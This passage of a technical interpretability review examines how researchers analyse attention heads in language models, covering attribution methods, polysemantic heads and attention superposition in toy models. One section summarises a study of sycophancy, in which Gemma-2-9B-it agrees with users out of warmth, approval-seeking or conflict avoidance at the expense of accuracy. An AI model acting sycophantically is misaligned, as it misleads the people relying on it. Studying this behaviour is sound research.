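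Direct logit attribution still credited the early head with a contribution. On the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", it showed the head favouring "bottom" over "top". It showed the same when Janiak and colleagues gave the head unrelated text as input, which offered no reason to favour "bottom". They had chosen this prompt and three others because the predicted word matched the direction of the head's output, so the examples show that the method can mislead but not how often it does. On ordinary samples of the training data, the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of the early head's apparent contribution on average.

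Even without erasure, a component's direct contribution can predict its total effect poorly. Lieberum and colleagues found that the two components of Chinchilla 70B with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects when patched, and had no satisfying explanation for the difference. Another head had a large total effect mainly because it supplied the queries of later heads, an indirect effect that direct logit attribution doesn't count.

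Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few directions along which a head's queries, keys or outputs vary most across many examples, without referring to the vocabulary. When the examples are plotted along two or three of these directions, those that the head treats differently may form separate clusters. But the directions that vary most may not affect the prediction. If one coordinate of an output ranges from −10 to 10 and no later layer uses it, while another ranges from −1 to 1 and decides the prediction, the first principal component captures 99% of the variance but nothing that affects the prediction. Luger and colleagues therefore use PCA to suggest hypotheses. Behaviours that look separate in the plot may not affect the attention score, and others may separate only in dimensions that the plot omits.

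A further option is to analyse the weights. Singular value decomposition rewrites the OV matrix as a sum of up to d_h simple operations:

x W_V W_O = Σₖ (x·uₖ) σₖ vₖ

Each term measures how much of the direction uₖ is in the stream, multiplies that amount by a fixed strength σₖ, and writes the result along vₖ. The uₖ are at right angles to one another, and so are the vₖ. Each term is thus as simple as a neuron without the non-linear function. The matrix M from above does not affect it, because the decomposition depends only on the product of W_V and W_O. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (Franco and Crovella, 2024) reports that earlier researchers had found singular vectors of OV matrices that people could interpret. *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) treats such directions as units of analysis, although some remain hard to interpret.

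The weights alone don't show which terms a head uses. A term with strength 10 adds only 0.1 if the stream's component along uₖ is 0.01, while a term with strength 1 adds 3 if the component is 3. Unlike singular vectors, the properties a model represents also aren't guaranteed to be at right angles to one another.

Feature-by-feature attribution, which Luger and colleagues used on the rhyming head, combines weights and activations. Each stream vector is a sum of learned features, a constant and an error. If feature f has activation α at the query position and feature g has activation β at the key position, the pair contributes

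α β (f W_Q W_Kᵀ gᵀ)

to the score, and all the pairs together with the constant and error terms add up to the full score. The output splits in the same way.

The resulting list is readable, but it explains a score, not an attention weight. Kamath and colleagues point out that positions compete in the softmax. A pair that adds 5 to the attended position's score does not explain the choice of position if it also adds 5 to every other position's score. They can compute the list for every position, but they have to search by hand for the features that lower the other positions' scores. The method also inherits the features' errors. When Kamath and colleagues tried to find out how Claude Haiku 3.5 recognises the right option in a multiple-choice question, error terms hid the inputs from other tokens and they had to stop.

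### Many dimensions and a single function

These views are needed because a head can write in more than one direction, but a head that does so may still perform only one function. A copying head, for example, raises the logit of whichever token it attends to. This is one function, but it needs a different output for each token, so a head restricted to one direction couldn't perform it. In the toy model, a head that writes (2, 0) after reading "are" and (0, 2) after reading "is" uses two dimensions for one rule. A polysemantic neuron, by contrast, performs several functions with one dimension.

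Luger and colleagues looked at a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that seems to have many dimensions but a single function. They call it the answer selection head because earlier work had found that it answers multiple-choice questions. A query feature for "about to answer a multiple-choice question" interacts with a key feature for "correct answer", and the OV circuit copies the label of that answer.

In ordinary text, none of the examples that activated the head most strongly was a multiple-choice question. PCA didn't help either, because the queries, keys and outputs each formed one continuous cloud without clusters, unlike those of another head, described in the next section, whose functions can be separated.

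Feature attributions suggested that the head followed a similar pattern in a multiple-choice question, a sentiment-classification task and a dialogue between two speakers. In each case, it appeared to match a signal that the model was about to produce relevant content with content the model had marked as relevant, then copy that content. But the features were different each time, and the multiple-choice query feature never occurred together with the sentiment key feature. The head could be performing a single function in different contexts, or many functions that happen to look alike.

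To decide between these, Luger and colleagues passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key weights and checked which other features then pointed the same way. The nearest were features for other kinds of relevant content. These features are almost at right angles in the residual stream, but the head's key weights make them similar, and its query weights do the same for the matching signals. There would be no obvious reason for this if the head's behaviours were separate.

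Their best guess is that the head has one function of high rank. The evidence for high rank seems stronger on the output side, where copying many kinds of content requires many directions. On the key side, mapping different features close together reduces the number of directions the head must distinguish.

Luger and colleagues are not fully convinced of their own reading. They examined a handful of examples and did not survey the head systematically. Their description, "relevant content", is also too loose to falsify, since a great deal of text would fit it. With a more precise description, they could search a whole dataset for examples that don't fit. They leave open whether other heads share this head's function, and how many dimensions such functions usually need. Two to six may be enough for most, and some may need nearly all of a head's dimensions.

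### Letters, lists and a three-dimensional subspace

An earlier study of such heads shows how a compact description can fail on prompts other than those used to produce it. In 2023, Lieberum and colleagues studied how Chinchilla 70B, which has 80 layers of 64 heads, answers multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark. Using direct logit attribution on 128 prompts, they found 45 components, 32 of them heads, that accounted for 80% of the total positive direct effect on the correct letter. The most interesting were the "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right answer and raise its logit.

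Each of these heads has 128-dimensional queries and keys. Lieberum and colleagues collected both on 1,024 prompts, subtracted the averages, and kept only the three directions with the most variation, which captured roughly 65% to 80% of the variance. Patching in attention computed from the three-dimensional versions had the same effect as using the full ones. The keys for A, B, C and D formed four clusters at the corners of a tetrahedron, and the queries for each answer pointed towards the matching cluster.

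Part of this compression comes from the task. Subtracting the overall average makes the four average keys sum to zero, so they span at most three dimensions, whatever the head does. Prompts that offer only four letters can't show whether the head would need more dimensions for a longer list.

Lieberum and colleagues therefore changed the prompts to test their guess that the three dimensions encoded a position in a list, such as "second item". Replacing the line breaks between options with full stops or semicolons made no significant difference. With random capital letters such as O, E, B and P as labels, the three-dimensional version recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the numbers 1 to 4, the model itself did poorly and the heads barely attended to the labels, so this test provides little evidence about the subspace. Lieberum and colleagues concluded that the heads use a somewhat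 general feature for position in a list together with something specific to the letters A to D. The three-dimensional version was accurate on the original prompts but only partly explains the heads.

### The signals behind one attention decision

Lieberum and colleagues looked for a single subspace that would serve a whole set of prompts. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) instead look for the subspace responsible for a head attending from one token to another in a single instance. In a summary of the same work, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, they describe the goal as finding the smallest set of earlier components and the smallest subspace such that the head would not have attended to that token if those components had not written to that subspace.

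Infinitely many subspaces are possible, so they take their candidates from the singular value decomposition of the QK matrix, W_Q W_Kᵀ. It turns the score into a sum with one term for each pair of directions, one on the query side and one on the key side. To deal with the competition between positions, they replace the softmax with a simpler measure, relative attention. With Sᵢⱼ for the score between query position i and key position j, and n for the number of positions the head can read from, it is

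relative attention = Sᵢⱼ − (1/(n − 1)) Σₘ≠ⱼ Sᵢₘ

This is the score of the attended token minus the average score of the others. It is positive whenever the token receives more than an equal share of the attention, and it splits exactly into contributions from each pair of directions and from each earlier component. The method keeps the smallest set of direction pairs whose contributions reach the total. If the contributions were 7, 3, 1 and −1, the total would be 10 and the first two would be enough. The method then uses the same rule to select the earlier components that wrote along those directions. The calculation needs only one forward pass and no contrasting prompt.

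Franco and Crovella report that the subspaces are consistently small and that interventions on them change the model's performance. Their 2024 paper, which used an earlier version of the method, studied GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. A head typically used 20 or fewer of its 64 pairs of directions for a token it attended to strongly, and often only two or three. These were not simply the pairs with the largest singular values. The numbers were also small on 256 passages of unrelated text, so the task doesn't explain them. Deleting one of these signals from the stream usually made the model worse at the task, and doubling it made the model better. The edits were so small that the cosine similarity between the stream before and after was generally above 0.999.

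A weakness of relative attention is that it treats all competing tokens alike. Suppose the attended token has a score of 10, one competitor has 9 and nine others have 0, so the attended token's weight is 0.73. Lowering the strong competitor's score by 5 raises that weight to nearly 1, while lowering a weak competitor's score by 5 barely changes it. Relative attention rises by 0.5 in both cases.

In a follow-up, *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) compute the real softmax. They remove one signal at a time, starting with those they estimate matter most, until the attention weight drops below a threshold. Each signal is now one component's output along one singular direction. For GPT-2 small on the indirect object task, the average traced circuit shrank from 205 nodes to 85, and for Gemma-2 2B from 688 to 87. Across the tasks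 they tried, most connections between components used a single direction. The threshold is a rule of thumb, and the method doesn't trace what caused an MLP layer to write a signal.

### From one example to the whole head

A head that needs only one or two directions to attend to a given token has a short description only if it uses the same directions across examples. If it uses two of its 64 pairs on every example, but not always the same two, it could use as many as 2,016 different combinations.

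Heads in GPT-2 small differ widely in how many pairs of directions they use across a task. Over 256 prompts, Franco and Crovella found that a previous-token head relied mainly on a single pair, so for that head the low dimension on each example carries over to the whole task. One S-inhibition head consistently used about six pairs. A name mover, head 9 of layer 9, used a larger set, and a duplicate-token head used a broad range.

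The directions can also depend on details of wording, as they do for the name mover. Franco and colleagues compared prompts in which the name to be predicted comes first ("While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to") with prompts in which it comes second ("Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to"). The head copies the right name in both formats, but the combined signals that reach it at the final token had a negative cosine similarity between the two. In the second format, four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a feature that an automatic labelling system described as "second item in a parallel pair". In the first format, the name to be copied is the first item, and the head relies on vaguer cues about repeated structure. A researcher who had studied only one format would have found a low-dimensional, readable and causally tested signal,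 but would have been wrong about the other format. In the multilingual model mGPT, the same components performed the task in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, with signals that were partly specific to each language.

A low-dimensional signal isn't necessarily readable either. Franco and colleagues had a language model write a short description of each signal from the text that activated it most. A language-model judge then checked whether the description fitted such text better than random text. The description passed for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. Passing only requires doing better than chance, and Franco and colleagues call the interpretations suggestive. The signals also concern only the QK circuit, so they can explain why a head attended to "Kelly" but not what it then wrote.

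The duplicate-token head uses a broad set of directions because it has to compare whole tokens, and two tokens can match or differ along any of those directions. Its behavior on the indirect object prompts can still be described in one sentence: it attends from a name to an earlier occurrence of the same name.

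## Heads that perform several functions

A polysemantic head performs unrelated functions in different texts. Ablating it removes all of these functions at once, and the measured effect depends on which ones the prompts require. Researchers need a rule for deciding when behaviors count as separate functions before they can test the claim by Mueller and colleagues that heads are "almost always polysemantic".

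### One function or several

A head has one function, by the simplest test, if a single rule covers everything it does. A head that copies surnames in one text and digits in another follows the rule "copy the attended token", so it has one function. The rule must predict where the head attends and what it writes in new texts, and it must be specific enough that it could be wrong. "Move useful information" fits almost any head, so if researchers accepted rules that loose, almost no head would count as polysemantic.

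Researchers can also plot the head's queries, keys or outputs, which may form distinct clusters if two of its behaviours are unrelated. Clusters are only a hint, however, because a copying head's outputs can cluster by token even though it follows one rule.

The most demanding test is whether a researcher can remove one behaviour and leave the others intact. Luger and colleagues propose a version of it for future work. For a head with three behaviours, they would look for the weights of three new heads that each perform one behaviour, and check that the new outputs add up to the old one:

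r W_O ≈ r¹W_O¹ + r²W_O² + r³W_O³

Each r on the right-hand side of the equation comes from a new head with its own attention pattern. If the equation holds across ordinary text, a researcher can remove one behaviour by deleting its term.

### Polysemantic without superposition

A network stores features in superposition when it spreads them over combinations of units, so that no single unit identifies a feature. Polysemantic neurons always involve superposition, but Luger and colleagues argue that a head can be polysemantic without it.

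The difference comes from the number of directions each unit can write in. Suppose a neuron with the fixed direction (1, 1) activates for both capitalised words and animal names. It adds a multiple of the same vector in both cases, so later layers can distinguish the two only with the help of other neurons. Suppose a head instead writes (2, 0) when it handles a year and (0, 2) when it handles a line break. A later component that reads only the first coordinate receives 2 for a year and 0 for a line break, so it can distinguish them from this head's output alone. A real head's output has dozens of dimensions, which leaves room for many such behaviours.

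A polysemantic head can still be in superposition if its behaviours also depend on what other heads write. Whether it is in superposition determines whether an experimenter can distinguish its functions using only its own output.

A head has only one set of attention weights at each position to determine where it reads, so two behaviours that apply at the same position have to share them. If each behaviour gives a different token a score of 5 and all other scores are very low, those two tokens each receive about half the attention, and the head writes a mixture of the two outputs. Behaviours that apply at different kinds of token avoid this conflict.

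### A head for years, long words and line breaks

The clearest example from a large model is an early-layer head in Claude Haiku 3.5. Earlier work had identified it as a line width head, which helps to compute how many characters the current line contains. When Luger and colleagues looked at the head on ordinary text, they found three behaviours:

| Behaviour | Example | Where the head attends |
|---|---|---|
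| Years | "1776", which the tokenizer splits into "1" and "776" | From "776" to "1" |
| Long words | "interpretability", split into "interpret" and "ability" | From "ability" to "interpret" |
| Line breaks | Text with several lines | From a line break to an earlier line break |

Most of the examples they browsed fitted one of the three behaviours. They then took the token pairs for which the head's output was largest and applied principal component analysis separately to the queries, keys and outputs. All three plots showed a distinct cluster for each behaviour. They labelled the points by fixed rules about the tokens, such as "a three-digit number directly after a 1", so the labels did not depend on the plots.

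The weights supported the same interpretation. In the answer selection head from the previous section, the key weights bring features for many kinds of content close together. But when Luger and colleagues repeated that analysis for a years feature in the line width head, the most closely related features were all about years.

An experiment by Luger and colleagues suggests that the head follows different rules for years and long words, although in both cases it attends from a later piece of a split string to an earlier one. The tokenizer splits every year from 1000 to 1999 in the same way, so a rule that simply joined split pieces would cover them all. Both the attention patterns and the feature attributions suggested that the head did handle all of them. But when Luger and colleagues tested each year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. The cause of the cut-off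 is unknown, so even this well-separated behaviour has not been fully described by a rule.

Luger and colleagues are fairly confident that the head is polysemantic, but they have not split it into three heads or determined whether it involves superposition. They chose it because its behaviours separated cleanly, so it shows what a polysemantic head can look like, but not how common such heads are.

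### Three behaviours tested by intervention

The work that Mueller and colleagues cite for "almost always polysemantic" also examines one head, but it includes interventions. It studies head 4 of layer 1 in a four-layer transformer without MLP layers. An earlier study of code had found that this head acted as an induction head at some points of a prompt and attended to recent tokens at others.

The researchers sampled 5,000 prompts from the model's training data of web text and code. This gave them about 5 million rows of attention, each containing the weights from one position to all the positions it can read. They assigned a row to a simple behaviour only if that behaviour accounted for at least 95% of the pattern. The most common behaviour was attending to a few previous tokens, followed by inactivity, in which attention goes to the markers at the start and end of a text. Some rows mixed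 previous-token attention with induction, and a large share fitted no category.

Token type did not determine the head's behaviour. For two tokens that combine a line break with indentation, about 87% of rows remained unclassified. Many of these rows seemed to follow another pattern, in which the head attends from an indented line break to one with deeper indentation.

For three behaviours, the researchers wrote code-like prompts with an obvious next token. They then replaced the head's attention at one position with attention to the start marker alone:

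| Behaviour | Prompts | Correct top prediction, before and after | Probability of the correct token, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 120 | 93%, 25% | 0.28, 0.09 |
| Attending to deeper indentation | 50 | 100%, 4% | 0.55, 0.11 |
| Attending to previous tokens | 50 | 100%, 80% | 0.87, 0.40 |

The same intervention at other positions in the prompts had little effect. The head therefore matters in three situations, at the position where each behaviour occurs.

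It is harder to say whether these are three functions. The interventions changed where the head reads, and the researchers did not work out how the head implements the behaviours. If its OV circuit copies whatever the head attends to, the three behaviours could be three ways of choosing what to copy. The single-rule test would still require a separate description for each way of choosing, even though the copying would be the same.

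### A survey of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small

These two examples cannot support a claim about most heads. The broadest evidence comes from *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024), which examined every head in GPT-2 small.

They trained a sparse autoencoder for each attention layer on the r vectors of its twelve heads, joined end to end. Each learned feature is a direction with 768 coordinates, of which 64 belong to each head. If dᵢₖ is the part of feature i that belongs to head k, the head's share of the feature is

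hᵢₖ = ‖dᵢₖ‖ / Σⱼ ‖dᵢⱼ‖

If one head's part has length 0.99 and each of the other eleven has length 0.03, the first head's share is 0.99 / 1.32 = 0.75. For each head, Kissane and colleagues took the ten features in which that head had the highest share. One researcher then inspected the texts that activated each feature and judged whether the ten features had a common theme.

| Judgement | Heads | Share |
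|---|---|---|
| All ten features related | 14 | 9.7% |
| All related except one or two | 8 | 5.6% |
| Two clear groups | 4 | 2.8% |
| More mixed | 118 | 81.9% |

Kissane and colleagues estimate from the 14 heads in the top row that at least 90% of heads in GPT-2 small are polysemantic. Not counting the eight heads with only one or two unrelated features as polysemantic lowers the figure to about 85%.

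The top features of head 2 in layer 10 suggested two unrelated roles, copying digits (as in "Image 2/8" followed later by "Image 5/8") and completing web addresses (such as those that begin with "pic.twitter.com/"). To test this without the autoencoder, Kissane and colleagues built prompts for each task and ablated the heads of layer 10. Ablating head 2 had the largest effect on the loss of any head in the layer on both tasks. This confirms that the head contributes to both, but they didn't report such a check for the other 129 heads they count as polysemantic.

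Kissane and colleagues call their estimate a lower bound. A head whose ten strongest features are related may have another role that appears only in lower-ranked features. They treat one unrelated feature among the ten as enough to rule out a single function.

That second step is less secure because, as the researchers acknowledge, the autoencoder can learn misleading features. They sampled 30 features per layer and judged between 60% and 97% to be interpretable, depending on the layer. Suppose that every head had a single function, that uninterpretable features were equally common among all the heads of a layer, and that the researcher counted each one as unrelated. Only about 24% of heads would then have ten related features, and about 65% would have no more than two exceptions. The actual figures in the survey were 10% and 15%. The errors could account for part of the 90%, but even on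 these harsh assumptions, no more than about a quarter of heads would have a single function.

The judgement also depends on how broadly the researcher defines a theme. All ten features of head 10 in layer 5 respond to the topic of a text and raise the logits of words related to it. Some of the topics were unrelated, so the researcher labelled the head polysemantic. Kissane and colleagues say that at a higher level it could count as a general context head with one function. They regard polysemanticity as a matter of degree, and a different researcher could reasonably reach a different percentage from the same features.

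The survey supports the claim that most heads in GPT-2 small perform several functions. Because it covers only that model, which has about 100 million parameters, it isn't enough to show that heads almost always do so in language models in general.

### Copy suppression and successor heads

Some heads appear to do one thing across all kinds of text. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small over the model's whole training distribution and described one main role, copy suppression. If earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, the head lowers that token's logit. This rule accounts for most of the head's effect.

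Kissane and colleagues found independent support for this description. Some features their autoencoder learned for layer 10 activate because a particular token occurred earlier, and they lower that token's logit. Head 7 contributed more to these features than any other head.

Copy suppression also explains why this head is one of those that lower the logit of the correct name in the indirect object circuit. The head seems to work against the task on those prompts alone, but it is following the same general rule, because "Mary" appears earlier in the sentence and earlier layers already predict it.

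Successor heads are a less convincing exception. They raise the logit of the next item in an ordered sequence, such as "17" after "16". This is a single rule, although it requires many output directions. Luger and colleagues list succession and copying as behaviours that may each be better understood as one unit. But a head that performs succession may also do other things. Kissane and colleagues cite the 2023 paper where Gould and colleagues named successor heads as evidence that heads are often polysemantic. The term "successor head" refers to a function that recurs in different models, and researchers must separately establish that a given head does nothing else.

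A few single-function heads are compatible with the claim that heads are "almost always" polysemantic. But they weaken the conclusion Mueller and colleagues draw from it, that researchers usually can't tell what a head does by observing its outputs. The line width head also weakens this conclusion, because it is polysemantic but its behaviours are fairly easy to recognise.

### Polysemanticity and model size

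Kadem and Zheng write that polysemanticity appears to increase with model scale because larger models put more functions into each head. They give no data or citation for this. The claim is plausible because larger models can do more things, but larger models also have more heads. Qwen3-8B has eight times as many heads as GPT-2 small, so it has more functions per head only if it has more than eight times as many functions.

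The known examples don't settle the question. Researchers have found polysemantic heads in a four-layer model, GPT-2 small and Claude Haiku 3.5, but have surveyed all the heads only in GPT-2 small. Kissane and colleagues also trained an autoencoder on one layer of Gemma-2B but did not survey its heads in a comparable way.

The relation between polysemanticity and model size remains a conjecture. A proper test would apply the same survey to several sizes of one model family. It would also control for the autoencoder, because a larger set of learned features may split one function into more pieces and make a head appear to have more functions.

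### Heads that contribute to several tasks

Three studies from 2026 compare components across tasks or related behaviours. They provide only indirect evidence about polysemanticity, because a head that performs a single function can contribute to many tasks. For example, a previous-token head could help with any task that depends on word order.

As described earlier, Li and Subramani found that ablating the components selected for one task often reduced performance on other tasks about as much. This is weak evidence that heads are polysemantic, because the selected components were often MLP blocks. With one of their two attribution methods, MLP blocks made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the selected sets in the two Gemma 2 models, so those results contain little information about heads.

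Heads made up a larger share in Llama-3.2-3B, but the components shared by all six tasks included only three of the model's 672 heads, compared with half of its 28 MLP blocks. Two of those heads attended to the relevant tokens whatever the task, which seems more like one general function than several unrelated ones. Most heads weren't among these shared components, but they could still have several functions that these tasks don't use.

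Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took a different approach in *Beyond Patching*, testing whether heads in GPT-2 small use the same directions on different tasks. They used twelve tasks, including indirect object identification, comparing numbers, and naming a country's capital, with 100 examples per task, each in five paraphrases. For each example, they computed the gradient of the loss with respect to each head's value and output weights and averaged it over the paraphrases. They then used singular value decomposition to find the main directions of these gradients for each head and task.

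If Uˢ and Uᵗ contain a head's directions for tasks s and t, and ρₛ and ρₜ are the numbers of directions, the overlap is

overlap = ‖(Uˢ)ᵀUᵗ‖² / min(ρₛ, ρₜ)

The numerator is the sum of the squared entries of the matrix. The overlap is 1 if one set of directions lies within the space spanned by the other, and 0 if the two sets are at right angles. If each task has two directions, one of them shared and the others at right angles, the overlap is 0.5. Zhang and colleagues combined the overlap with each head's importance to classify heads as universal, shared by a family of tasks, or specific to one task.

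They classified nine heads in the first three layers as universal. To test this, they restricted the residual stream to directions associated with a chosen set of heads. Using the universal set raised the logit difference on all twelve tasks, by 0.86 to 4.51. Specialised heads were mostly in layers 7 to 11.

The task-specific label can cover heads that differ widely in how many tasks they affect. Head 11 in layer 10 affected only one task, about people and pronouns, and raised its logit difference by just 0.05. Head 11 in layer 8 was labeled as specific to country capitals, where it raised the logit difference by 0.40, but it also raised the logit difference by 0.27 on naming a person's country and by 0.42 on a gender-bias task. Its effect on capitals was larger than its effect on gender bias only when measured relative to random heads, with z-scores of 46 and 18. Zhang and colleagues interpret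 this head as one that reads an attribute of a named entity. That function could explain its effects on all three tasks, so they are not clear evidence of polysemanticity.

Some of their claims of specificity are stronger than their results support. They write that a pair of heads for comparing numbers had z-scores below 1 in absolute value on the ten other tasks, but their table shows a drop of 0.50 on indirect object identification, with a z-score of at least 5. The method also leaves out the query and key weights, so it can't detect when a head writes in the same way on two tasks but attends to tokens by different rules.

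The third study concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) presented Gemma-2-9B-it with 948 situations involving social pressure. Each situation came with a neutral prompt for comparison and with system prompts that set three personas, which agreed out of warmth, to gain approval, or to avoid conflict.

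A linear classifier could tell the three modes apart perfectly from the residual stream from layer 14 onwards. The system prompts may have helped the classifier, but when the situation alone induced the modes, a classifier still reached 96.7% accuracy at layer 18. A classifier that saw only the model's answers was right 57.8% of the time.

The heads were much less distinct than the activations. Jain and colleagues ablated 96 heads in six layers and found 26 that mattered more for the warm mode than for the other two. No head mattered selectively for seeking approval or avoiding conflict. Even ablating all the highest-priority heads for the warm mode together had less than 5% of the effect of removing the whole layer. Their abstract refers to "distinct attention circuitry", but in their detailed findings the modes largely share heads.

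Each shared head may have one function rather than three, since all three modes lead the model to agree with the user and the head may contribute to that in the same way each time. The differences in the residual stream could be differences in the input to a single rule that the head applies. Separable activations are therefore stronger evidence of polysemanticity when they come from the head's own queries, keys and outputs, as they did for the line width head, and when the behaviours have no obvious rule in common.

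### How narrow prompts make a head look single-purpose

Ablating a head can reveal a function only if the head performs that function on the prompts tested. Suppose a head copies names and also completes web addresses. If all the prompts are about people in shops, ablating the head damages only the copying, so it looks like a name-copying head. More prompts of this kind would make the estimated effect on copying more precise but would not reveal the other function.

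Control tasks can reveal a head's second function only if at least one of them uses that function. Suppose that 5% of all possible tasks use it and a researcher picks eleven control tasks at random. The probability that none of the eleven uses it is 0.95¹¹, or about 57%, so the head would look specific to the main task more often than not.

Head 2 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small may really perform several functions. Zhang and colleagues classify it as specific to the indirect object task, while Kissane and colleagues found that it had the largest effect in its layer on copying digits and completing web addresses. Neither paper compares these results, which are compatible because the twelve tasks Zhang and colleagues tested include neither of the other two. Copying names and copying digits may well be one function, but completing a web address with characters that are not in the prompt is harder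 to describe as the same function.

The heads labelled as specific to indirect object identification may not be specific to it, even within the twelve tasks. In Zhang and colleagues' table, this set also changed the logit difference by −0.53 on naming the colour of an object. Li and Subramani cite Merullo and colleagues (2024), who found that the circuits for indirect objects and coloured objects in the larger GPT-2 Medium shared 78% of their heads.

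Narrow prompts can also make two different heads look the same. GPT-2 small has two induction heads in layer 5, heads 1 and 5, and both attend to the token that followed an earlier match. Kissane and colleagues varied the number of matching tokens. With one matching token, head 5 gave the expected next token an average attention of about 0.7, and head 1 gave it less than 0.3. With two or more, head 1's average attention to that token rose above 0.7.

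They then took real texts with longer matches and changed one token so that only a single token still matched. Head 1's average attention fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5 still averaged 0.43. Head 1 therefore depends mainly on a longer match. Prompts that always repeat long strings would not reveal this.

Finally, several rules can fit a set of prompts equally well. In the indirect object circuit, Wang and colleagues found that some heads pass on the location of the repeated name, but they did not determine how the model represents this location. Nearly all the prompts begin with a phrase such as "Mary and John", so a name's position in the sentence correlates with its position relative to "and".

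Kissane and colleagues separated the two by changing the names and adding text that shifted the positions, while keeping the repeated name on the same side of "and". When they patched the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 from these altered prompts at the second occurrence of the name, 93% of the logit difference remained, measured relative to zero ablation. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", 43% remained. The signal depends largely on whether the name came before or after "and". The word itself is not the whole explanation, because six replacement words left between 29% and 68% of the logit difference.

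## Functions spread across several heads

A single function can also be spread across several heads, the reverse of polysemanticity, so a researcher who studies only one of them sees a fragment of the function. In attention superposition, an attention function is spread this way and each of the heads also takes part in other functions. If this is common in language models, an experiment on a single head measures a mixture of fragments, and a head that looks meaningless may be part of a coherent function.

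Polysemanticity, redundancy and cooperation between heads can all occur without superposition. When several heads can each do a whole job, as backup heads can when the main ones are missing, a researcher can identify the job by studying any one of them. Heads can also cooperate by doing separate parts of a task. In the indirect object circuit, for example, a researcher can describe the roles of the S-inhibition heads and the name movers separately. Luger and colleagues likewise don't count a group of line-breaking heads in Claude Haiku 3.5 as an example of superposition, because each head is interpretable by itself, even though together they produce a complex behaviour.

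*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, reserving the term for a layer that implements more computations than the number of heads it spreads them across. Two functions mixed across two heads would meet the first definition but not this one. Some sharing is unavoidable when there are more functions than heads, but in the two-head case the model could have given each function its own head, so the mixing needs some other explanation.

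### Skip-trigrams that need two heads

The idea came from toy models. Adam Jermyn, Chris Olah and Tom Henighan described the first in the May 2023 edition of *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic's series of informal research notes. They trained small one-layer transformers on random tokens in which certain skip-trigrams (patterns such as "keep … in" followed by "mind") occurred more often than they would by chance.

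They chose skip-trigrams that begin with the same token but end differently, like "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". One head can't implement both without errors, as an earlier section explained. When the data contained more of these incompatible patterns than the model had heads, the model spread each pattern across at least two heads.

At first the researchers didn't know how the heads managed this. In the July edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023), Tom Conerly, Jermyn and Olah reported that two heads are enough for a large number of such patterns, with no errors. The algorithm looks like this with invented numbers:

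| Text | Head 0 adds | Head 1 adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "keep … in" | "mind" +5 | nothing | "mind" +5 |
| "keep … at" | "bay" +5 | nothing | "bay" +5 |
| "in", with no "keep" before it | "mind" +5 | "mind" −5 | 0 |

Head 0 always attends to the current token and predicts as if "keep" had occurred. If "keep" has occurred, head 1 attends to it and writes nothing. Otherwise, head 1 attends to the current token and cancels head 0's prediction.

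Zeroing head 1 in this model changes nothing on prompts containing "keep", so anyone who tested only those prompts would wrongly conclude that head 0 is solely responsible for the behavior. On other texts, the same ablation makes the model predict "mind" after every "in".

It is debatable whether this counts as superposition. In the clean version above, each head has a job that can be described in one sentence, which looks more like cooperation. The trained models were messier, with each head handling a subset of the patterns. Even so, Conerly and his co-authors were no longer certain that "attention head superposition" was the best description, at least if the term refers to features as directions in activation space.

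*An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* describes a related case in which the attending token stays the same, but what a head should copy from one earlier token depends on other earlier tokens that the head isn't attending to. A two-head model solved the task perfectly, and its heads again seemed to act as conditionals, using the competition between tokens in the softmax.

### Five functions in two heads

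A later toy model, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), is closer to what researchers mean by superposition in neurons. Jermyn, Olah and Conerly defined five ideal attention heads, each with its own OV weights. For every training example, they generated a random residual stream and a random attention pattern for each head. The target was the sum of the five heads' outputs, passed through a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero.

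The model had to reproduce this target with two heads. It received the five attention patterns and learned a matrix that mixed them into two, and it used the same matrix to mix the five sets of OV weights into two. Let mₖ be the pair of numbers that gives function k's share in each of the two heads, Aₖ its attention pattern, Wₖ its OV weights and X the residual stream. Multiplying everything out gives, before the ReLU,

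output = Σₖ Σₗ (mₖ·mₗ) Aₖ X Wₗ

The terms with k = l are the five functions the model is supposed to perform. Every other term is an error that combines one function's attention with another function's OV weights. The errors would vanish if the vectors mₖ were all at right angles to each other, which is possible with five heads. With two heads, the vectors have only two dimensions, so at most two of them can be at right angles and some errors remain. If the five vectors had length 1 and pointed to the corners of a regular pentagon, each correct term would have a weight of 1 and each error would have a weight of 0.31 or −0.81.

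Errors of this size are tolerable only if the terms they multiply are usually close to zero. This may explain why Jermyn and his co-authors tended to find superposition only when the OV weights were sparse (mostly zeros). Their model learned a mixing matrix with a geometry much like that in *Toy Models of Superposition*, an earlier study in which small networks stored more features than they had neurons, often by arranging the features in regular shapes.

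In the experiment, the model is given its attention patterns and can combine them with negative weights. A real head has to compute its pattern from its own queries and keys, and its softmax can't produce negative weights. The result shows that two heads' outputs can carry five functions if suitable patterns are available, but not that training would produce such patterns.

### Regression tasks that share heads

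He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, trained whole attention layers, including queries and keys. Each prompt lists example pairs of a vector x and a number y, where y is a weighted sum of x's coordinates plus noise. The weights differ between prompts, so the model has to work them out from the examples and then predict y for a new vector, x_q.

With one task and two heads, training always produced a positive head and a negative head. The positive head averages the y values with more weight on examples that resemble x_q, and the negative head puts more weight on examples that don't. The prediction is a multiple of the difference:

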